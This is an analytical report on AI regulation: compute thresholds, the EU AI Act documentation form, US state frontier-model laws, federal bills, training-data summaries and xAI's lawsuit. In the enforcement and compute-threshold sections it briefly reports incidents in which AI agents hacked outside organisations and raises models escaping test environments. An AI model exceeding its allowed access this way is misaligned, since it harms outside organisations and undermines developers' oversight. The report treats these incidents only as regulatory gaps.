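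### Why more compute need not mean a better model

Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than additional compute has. Ho and colleagues had tried to measure this contribution a year earlier. They needed a single scale of capability because no test is both easy enough for old models and hard enough for new ones. They assumed that every model has one capability number and every test has one difficulty number, and that the score depends on the gap between them. A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. They then fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Epoch AI's public capability index uses the same approach.

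Next they related capability to compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute when algorithms and data stay the same, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes in each generation in the same way, so compute should explain most of the difference between them. The average *k* was 0.168, and among the most capable models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

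For comparison, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year in total. Slightly more of this came from better recipes than from more compute, which is a more modest claim than Kaplan's. His claim also covers a different year, and Anthropic has exact compute figures for its own models.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations give 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20 times, for reasons Ho and colleagues could not identify. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. They also got a higher central estimate, about 9 times a year, when they followed the models with the best recipes instead of those with the highest capability. If outsiders overestimated compute by more for recent models than for older ones, the newer recipes look worse than they are, and the true gain is larger than sixfold.

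Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between capability and the size of the pretraining run. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures that Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904, and o3's was barely lower, at 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 scored only 137, below o1 and o3, despite a clearly better pretraining loss of 0.876.

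### How fast a fixed threshold ages

California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. The table shows how much compute a dangerous capability would take in later years, at three of the rates that Ho and colleagues found, if it took exactly 10²⁶ FLOP in the year a legislature set the threshold.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
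|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 20× | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² | 9 months |

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. At sixfold gains a year, that would offset about 15 months of progress. Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, even without limiting the pace of its research.

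The later columns of the table are less reliable than the first, because they rest on the assumption that a new technique helps small training runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many techniques help little or even do harm in small runs and become more valuable as compute grows. Mixture-of-experts may be one of them. If so, a gain that a frontier developer measures at 10²⁶ FLOP does not carry over fully to a small company working at 10²³ FLOP, and dangerous capabilities will reach small runs more slowly than the table indicates. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

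A threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more developers exceed any fixed threshold, including some whose models are far behind the best. Lawmakers may have to raise the threshold over time to single out the few leading developers, but they have to lower it to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, so no fixed threshold can do both for long.

### The case for keeping compute thresholds

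Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it. A law with a compute threshold can therefore require them to prepare security and tests before the model exists, which isn't possible with a threshold based on test results. Small developers can also tell, without paying for testing, that the law doesn't apply to them.

Large amounts of compute are also difficult to hide. At 40% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 30,000 H100 chips more than three months, and a run of that size leaves purchase records, electricity bills and often a contract with a cloud company. Detection gets harder as the threshold falls. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 300 of these chips for the same period, which is within reach of many companies and universities, so inspectors would have far more places to watch.

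For that reason, backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train them. Nesov replied that the effect on these agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer techniques make training three times as efficient, an equally capable model still takes 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a fair point about the present, but at the rates in the table it holds for only a year or two.

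Compute thresholds also misclassify some models in ways that lowering the thresholds won't fix. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover Llama 3.1 405B, which is now far behind the frontier, but miss DeepSeek-V3, which was at least as capable when it came out. Missing a capable model is worse than covering an outdated one, which does little harm if the only consequence is a round of tests that the model easily passes. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports a similar gap after a hack involving OpenAI, though a law can also miss an incident because of how it defines harm.

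The most prominent alternative is pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data, so limits based on it don't become outdated in the same way as limits based on compute. But like compute, loss doesn't translate into capability at a steady rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, a sevenfold acceleration. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that measures of capability have not sped up nearly as much.

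Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Anthropic's best public model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has 0.761, but the companies used different texts, so the two figures can't be compared. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no commercial effect, for instance by changing how training winds down, because customers never see the number. Understating compute would mean falsifying records that chip suppliers and cloud companies can contradict. But a developer can legally lower the compute it reports by moving some from the final run to teacher models and synthetic data, unless the rule counts those as well.

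A rule could avoid that loophole by using a developer's total compute instead of the compute for a single run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Added to the compute breakdown that Anthropic has published, a total would identify the companies able to build frontier models even if each training run stayed small. Regulators would still need tests to find out which models are dangerous.

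## What laws and bills require about model design and testing

European Union law entitles officials to many of the technical facts that developers withhold from the public, including exact parameter counts and training compute. US states with laws on frontier models instead make developers publish documents about how they manage catastrophic risks, which contain almost nothing about how they built the model. Congress has passed no law of either kind, although one House bill would make some compute information public.

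### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to sort models. Under July 2025 guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. GPT-3's training took about three times that much. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer of such a model must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can waive the extra duties, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies.

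The EU counts compute more broadly than California does. The AI Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation along with pretraining and fine-tuning, which makes it harder for developers to lower their count by moving compute out of the final training run. California's definition covers the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

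The EU duties took effect for new models on August 2, 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until August 2, 2027, to bring older models into compliance. The 2027 deadline applies to Claude 4, o3, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Granite 3.3, which all came out before August 2025.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission accepted as adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed. Companies outside the Code have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way. According to the Commission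 guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, these companies may also get more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

### The EU form, field by field

The Code's transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which a developer can complete before releasing a model and then has to keep up to date. Downstream providers get their part of the information without asking, while the AI Office has to request what it needs. National authorities, which supervise high-risk products built on these models, have to request information through the AI Office.

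| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | General description, about 20 words | Same | Same |
| **Main design choices in the model** | About 100 words, with reasons | Same | Nothing |
| **Total parameters** | Two significant figures | One of eight size ranges | One of eight size ranges |
| **Training process** | Stages, methods and what the model optimises for, about 400 words | Same | Nothing |
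| **Reasons for training choices** | About 200 words | Same | Nothing |
| **Amount of data** | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| **Training time** | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | One of four ranges, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| **Training compute** | FLOP to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| **Training energy** | Megawatt-hours to two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
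| **Compute to run the model** | FLOP for a sample task | Same | Nothing |

The form's architecture field requires very little detail. Its example answer is "a transformer architecture", so OpenAI's GPT-4 report would have satisfied the requirement, even though it withheld nearly everything about how the model was built.

The numbers on the form can be used to estimate others that it doesn't ask for. If DeepSeek had completed the form for V3, the AI Office would see 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. Dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens gives about 37 billion active parameters. A national authority would see only 10²⁴ FLOP and 10¹³ tokens, so the same calculation would give it about 17 billion, less than half the true count.

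This calculation works for V3 because nearly all of its compute went into pretraining. For a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, the AI Office would also need to know how the compute was split between stages, but the form has no field for that. The office can at least check the reported compute against the chip-days.

Downstream providers learn far less. An annex to the Act entitles them to the model's architecture and number of parameters, but the form gives the number only as a range. GPT-3 and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B both fall between 100 and 500 billion. The imprecision probably does little harm to a company that rents access to a model, since it can check price, speed and quality. Not being told how the model was trained is a bigger loss, because that information could help explain where the model is likely to fail. They do get a general description of how the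 developer cleaned its data.

Downstream providers can also ask a developer for more information. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), the developer must normally answer within 14 days if the provider needs the information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The developer can still protect its trade secrets.

Officials must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and can request only items that are strictly necessary for their task. Article 78 of the Act requires them to keep the information confidential and protects trade secrets. The EU therefore protects commercial information mainly by restricting the officials who read it, whereas a public document can protect it only by leaving it out. The public has no right to see any of the form, though the Code encourages developers to consider publishing some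 of it. The Act separately requires a public summary of training data.

Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP must also keep a detailed description of the architecture, the evaluations and the safety mitigations, which the AI Office can request. They must send the office a report on the model's risks before release. The Code sets standards for the testing behind that report. Kodama and Chen explain that evaluators should have at least 20 business days with the model, enough computing power and staff, and, where security allows, access to the model's internal activity and a version with minimal safeguards. The developer should normally bring in independent evaluators as well, unless the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.

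### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office had no power to compel anyone to hand over this information. It gained that power on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now also evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began.

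On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler concludes that the office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen mentioned no questions about architecture, parameters or compute,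 so the Commission seems to have used its new powers first for security and copyright. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission has to send another before it can impose a fine.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The documentation duty has a similar gap, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and the Code requires the documentation only once a developer puts a model on the market. A company could therefore use a very capable model internally for months before it has to complete the form.

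### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strictest rules are for "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims.

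A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which mitigations it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each company chooses its own thresholds, tests and mitigations, but it must then follow its framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation.

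This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is hard to break. The fines are also small compared with the EU's 3% of turnover, which is $15 million for a company with revenue of $500 million. The difference is far larger for the biggest developers.

SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every covered developer must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders took part. Developers can meet the reporting requirement by including all this information in a system card.

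The required contents don't include architecture, parameter count, training compute, energy use, the stages of training or tests of general ability. A developer could comply without publishing any mathematics or coding scores, as long as it summarised its tests for catastrophic risks.

SB 53 requires the report only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Anthropic's statement about its compute is correct, most of the Claude models released in 2026 don't need one. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, and if its largest models exceed the threshold, as outside estimates suggest, it still needs a framework. But a less forthcoming company could release a highly capable model just below the threshold without a report.

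SB 53 covers internal use of models, which the EU form doesn't. Large developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, usually every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries go to the state and cover risk, so they don't give the public the missing information about model design.

### What New York and Illinois add

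New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as very similar to California's SB 53, except that developers must write more detailed frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours instead of the 15 days California normally allows. Requiring more detail should make it harder for developers to write vague commitments, though they still decide what to commit to.

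Illinois followed California and New York in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law modeled on theirs, Maggie Dougherty reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Its main addition is an independent audit of large developers, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Readers can't tell from a published framework whether the company follows it, and an audit could help with that. It probably won't reveal much about how a model works, since the underlying law doesn't require that.

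Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for whistleblowers with monthly updates, as does the passage of California's law that Kodama and Chen quote. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also presents Illinois as stronger than California on whistleblowers because of these requirements, but the difference is smaller than the firm suggests. New York has no whistleblower provisions.

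MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical, and notes that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard. These laws would let OpenAI continue to withhold its models' size and training compute. Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks and cites, among other examples, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

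The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good reason not to write particular tests or safeguards into law, but a weaker reason not to require disclosure of architecture and compute. A duty to publish a parameter count would go out of date much more slowly than a duty to run a certain test.

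### H.R. 8094 and other federal proposals

The federal bill that deals most directly with technical disclosure is H.R. 8094, the U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs introduced it in March 2026. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, a year to write disclosure rules covering eight categories of information:

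1. The sources of training data and how the developer collects it, including from users
2. The size and composition of the data, in broad terms
3. Data governance procedures
4. Intended purposes, known limitations, version history, the date the training data ends and how the developer handles incidents
5. Supported languages
6. Efforts to follow a federal risk framework, an approved technical standard or a company's specification of how its model should behave
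7. Results on public or industry-standard benchmarks, including the model's precautions in 12 sensitive areas such as medicine, weapons and elections
8. The computing power used to train and operate the model

The bill's official title refers to "training data and algorithms", but none of its eight categories covers architecture, parameter count or training methods. The bill lets the FTC decide how precise the compute figure must be. If the FTC accepted an upper limit, the one Anthropic has already given might be enough for most of its 2026 models. If the FTC required two significant figures, as the EU form does, the public would see a figure that only the AI Office can now demand.

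H.R. 8094 has a wider reach than SB 53. It would cover a company whose model meets any one of several criteria, including exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, having more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or performing well at tasks that could seriously endanger security, public health or civil rights. A popular model would therefore be covered even if it was trained efficiently. Parts of the bill are poorly drafted. For example, it would let the FTC update a threshold for "monthly output instances" but contains no such threshold.

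A more serious problem is the exemption for any "fully open-source model", a term the bill doesn't define. If open weights are enough, DeepSeek and Meta could release major models and disclose nothing about their data. If the term also requires an adequate account of the training data, none of the sixteen open releases that Mozilla examined would qualify.

The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless it passes first. Another approach is to extend the state laws nationwide. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, as essentially a federal version of the New York, Illinois and California rules. If the draft kept those states' list of what developers must disclose,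 it would not require them to disclose architecture or compute.

Later proposals rely more on government testing. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators working inside a company could learn a model's design directly, but the public would learn it only if the law also required publication.

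### What developers may redact

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If the New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical to SB 53, they presumably allow similar redactions.

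H.R. 8094 has a similar list of permitted grounds for redaction but leaves out trade secrets. A developer could redact what it must to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, and would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. Anthropic usually withholds details to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property, which would be a permitted ground for redaction in California but not under the House bill.

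Developers would probably cite security instead, as Google already does for exact compute figures. The FTC could also keep "sensitive" information off the public website, and that term is broad enough to include some trade secrets.

The House bill is weaker than EU law in that it lets developers redact information they submit to the FTC as well as what they publish, so the regulator might receive an incomplete document. Under the EU's Code, developers of systemic-risk models must give the AI Office their full, unredacted safety framework within five business days of completing it. They can remove commercially sensitive details from the summaries they publish.

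### No requirement to report the capability cost

None of these laws and bills specifically requires a developer to report how much its safety interventions reduce a model's general ability. The EU form has no field for it. SB 53 covers whether mitigations work against catastrophic risks, and the state laws that followed it don't appear to go further. H.R. 8094 comes closer, since its seventh category combines benchmark results with safety precautions. But it doesn't require results with and without those precautions, or specify which version of the model the developer should test. So a company could publish scores from before safety training and describe the safeguards on the finished product.

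A recital in the safety chapter of the EU's Code encourages methods that reduce a risk while preserving useful abilities, such as blocking help with biological weapons without unduly weakening a model's biomedical skills. The Code also provides for evaluators to test a version with minimal safeguards, if one exists. That version could often serve as the comparison model, but evaluators use it to look for dangerous capabilities, and nobody has to run the same general tests on it and on the released model.

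Downstream companies and the AI Office might still be able to obtain the information under existing EU law. A company that makes software for hospitals could ask a developer how much its biological-weapons filter lowers accuracy on ordinary medical questions. Downstream providers seem to be entitled to understand this kind of limitation, although the developer could dispute that the figure is necessary or call it a trade secret. The AI Office can also request information that the form doesn't cover. Its main concern is risk, so its case would be less direct, but it could argue that developers will be tempted to weaken a safeguard that greatly reduces a model's capabilities.

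The table shows the main demands, who would receive the information, and their legal status in early December 2026.

| Demand | Recipient | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| General architecture and size range | Downstream providers in the EU | In force; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| Parameter count, training compute, chip-days and energy | EU AI Office, on request | In force; the form is voluntary, the underlying duty is not |
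| Detailed architecture, evaluations and mitigations for systemic-risk models | EU AI Office, on request | In force |
| Safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk tests | The public, under SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| A similar but more detailed framework | The public, under New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| A similar framework, with an independent audit | The public and an auditor, under Illinois law | Signed July 2026 |
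| Training and operating compute, benchmark results, and size and composition of data | The public and the FTC, under H.R. 8094 | Bill in a House committee |
| A federal version of the state rules | Mainly the public, under the Great American AI Act | Discussion draft |
| Government evaluation of advanced models | A new regulator, under the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Proposed |
| Capability cost of safety interventions | No one | Not in any of these laws or bills |

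## Public summaries of training data

The European Union and California both require developers to describe their training data publicly, but neither requires them to do the same for architecture or training compute. Most leading developers have now published these summaries. Readers can learn from them what kinds of data a model was trained on, and sometimes which large websites the data came from, but they usually can't tell whether the developer used a particular book, photograph or personal record.

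### What the EU template asks for

The AI Act calls for a "sufficiently detailed" summary. According to its preamble, the summary should cover all the data broadly rather than in technical detail. The AI Office (2025) planned a simple template that developers could complete in prose. It was meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights while taking account of trade secrets.

The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) has three parts. The first identifies the developer and the model, and gives the kinds of content, the languages, the amount of data and the latest date of collection. The second covers the data's sources, and the third describes how the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary must cover data from every stage of training, including post-training.

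The required detail depends on the source:

- **Public datasets:** The developer names each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets it used for that type of content. It can describe the rest in general terms.
- **Licensed data:** The developer discloses whether it has licences from rights holders and for what type of content, but not who they are.
- **Other private datasets:** The developer names those that are publicly known and describes the others.
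- **Scraped web pages:** The developer names its crawlers, explains how they behave and when they collected data, and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **User data:** The developer discloses whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services.
- **Synthetic data:** The developer names the models that generated the data, if they are on the market.

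Developers give the amount of data in one of three bands, which for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. These bands are too wide to tell most models apart. The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, and the top one would include Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and almost any other recent frontier model. The AI Office can ask for the amount to two significant figures.

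The domain list is the most informative part of the template. A small share of websites holds much of the web's text, so the top 10% of domains probably account for most of what a developer scraped. But the other 90%, including most personal sites and small publishers, stay off the list. The list also doesn't have to show how much text came from each domain. If someone has copied a novel onto another website, the author would have to recognise that site's name in the list to learn that the novel may have been scraped.

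Developers report data from a public collection such as Common Crawl under public datasets, so they can name the collection without listing its websites. Important sources can also go unnamed under the 3% rule. English Wikipedia made up less than 1% of the text that OpenAI collected for GPT-3, so OpenAI would not have had to name it, even though training included more than three passes through it.

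### California's 12 topics

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a "high-level summary" that covers at least 12 topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes a court ruling that lists them. The table compares these topics with the EU template, with the law's numbering in parentheses.

| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
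|---|---|---|
| **Sources** | Large public datasets, top web domains, general description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets (1) |
| **Purpose** | Nothing | How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose (2) |
| **Amount** | One of three bands for each type of content | Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers (3) |
| **Type** | Types of content and languages | Types of data points (4) |
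| **Copyright** | How the developer respected opt-outs | Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain (5) |
| **Licences** | Whether the developer licensed data, and for what type of content | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets (6) |
| **Personal data** | Whether the developer used data from its users | Whether the datasets include personal information (7) or aggregate consumer information (8) |
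| **Processing** | Removal of illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose (9) |
| **Dates** | Latest date of collection, and the period of web crawling | Period of collection (10) and dates of first use (11) |
| **Synthetic data** | Which models generated it | Whether the developer used it (12) |

California's law covers a few subjects that the EU template leaves out, but it usually requires less detail. It provides no standard form and doesn't define "high-level", so a developer can try to cover several topics in a sentence each. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has challenged the law in court, and one question in the case is whether such short answers are enough.

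The California law goes further in other ways. It applies to free and paid generative AI systems of any size released since January 2022, and to substantial updates such as fine-tuning. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that AB 2013, unlike SB 53, has no provision for redacting trade secrets.

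### What three readers can learn from OpenAI's summary

OpenAI's California summary shows how little a developer may disclose. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad categories: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018.

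A novelist can learn from OpenAI's summary that the company trained on public internet material and licensed data, but not which websites, licensors or individual works it used. The summary also doesn't distinguish between models, so a novelist who knew that OpenAI had collected a book couldn't tell which model was trained on it. An EU summary would be more useful because the novelist could check its list of top domains for a publisher's website or a known piracy site. Finding one would still not prove that the developer copied the book.

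A privacy researcher can learn from OpenAI's summary that information from users went into training. This is a useful basis for further questions, but the summary doesn't show how many conversations OpenAI used, how long it kept them or how it removed names. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't explicitly disclose whether it captured private information, although this is one of California's 12 topics. People also can't find out from the summary whether their own medical history is in the data.

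For a safety researcher, the most useful fact is that OpenAI trained on synthetic data, since a model can acquire behaviors from the model that generated its training text. The researcher doesn't learn which model generated the text, though the EU template would require OpenAI to name it if it is on the market. Neither summary has to reveal whether the developer removed material that could help someone build a biological weapon. The EU template covers the removal of illegal content, but most virology papers that contain dangerous information are legal. The template also has no field for overlap between training data and tests, which the researcher would need to know to interpret the model's scores.

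### Who has published, and how well

In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary of their training data, seven months after the EU began requiring one for new models. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five summaries, mostly from small open-source developers, and gave all but Microsoft's a passing grade. They suspected that the large companies were exploiting the Commission's inability to enforce the rule before August 2.

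All three companies have since published summaries. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps a list of summaries and grades them for transparency and usefulness. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, of which the lab has graded 64. The lab has also found 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't appear to have one. The table shows the results for some of the main developers.

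| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swiss AI Initiative** | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| **Google** | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| **xAI** | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| **Mistral** | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| **OpenAI** | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| **Anthropic** | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| **Meta** | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| **DeepSeek** | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |
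| **IBM** | 0 | – | – | 4 |

Only 11 of the 64 summaries earned a B+ or better for usefulness. All but Adobe's came from small companies and public or nonprofit projects, such as the French developer Pleias and the Swiss national model Apertus. Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that a well-funded lab could publish an equally useful summary. Such a lab could find the staff, but small developers that rely on public data have less to hide and fewer lawsuits to worry about.

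A summary's grades for transparency and usefulness can differ considerably. Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 got an A+ for transparency but only a C+ for usefulness, while Adobe's Firefly got a C+ for transparency and a B+ for usefulness. Grades were identical across OpenAI's graded summaries and nearly identical across Anthropic's, which suggests that each company reuses much of its text from one model to the next.

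IBM's absence is surprising, since it disclosed nearly everything about its training data to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Writer, which also scored high on the index, has two models that seem to need a summary but none on the list. Either company may have published the information in a different form or in a place that AIAL missed. AIAL calls its count of missing summaries preliminary and says its biggest difficulty has been finding summaries, because developers have no common practice for where to put them. A single document may also cover several models. For instance, AIAL found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Terra or Sol.

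The grades are not legal findings. AIAL's list shows who has published a summary, but readers can't tell from a C whether the developer completed every field of the template. The Commission will have to decide how much detail is sufficient. AIAL cites an August 2026 report by the news outlet Euractiv that AI labs were at odds with the EU over "half-hearted" data disclosures, and notes that the AI Office is investigating compliance. No fine has followed so far.

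### xAI's case against the California law

xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. A day later it published a brief summary that, in its view, revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued.

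In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it, and xAI considers forced publication a taking because it ends that control. As an example, xAI said that most developers might collect legal rulings from court websites, while one that found a less obvious source would have a better model until its rivals learned where to look.

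Judge Jesus Bernal rejected this argument on March 4 as too abstract. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap and never alleged that its own were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but a company has to identify its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field.

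Other companies' disclosures make xAI's claim harder to win. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted California summaries, and if the state accepts such general ones, xAI can comply without revealing much. Sokhansanj thinks xAI would then have to show why its summary would be more damaging. xAI has since published EU summaries, which also weaken its position because their contents can no longer be secret. In xAI's favour, AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed, when a developer could reasonably expect to keep its data confidential. The state also declined to rule out enforcement against xAI, which is why Bernal let the company sue.

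The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. xAI argued that California was forcing it to speak about how it builds its models, and that the law's exemptions favoured some purposes over others. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the courts review the law:

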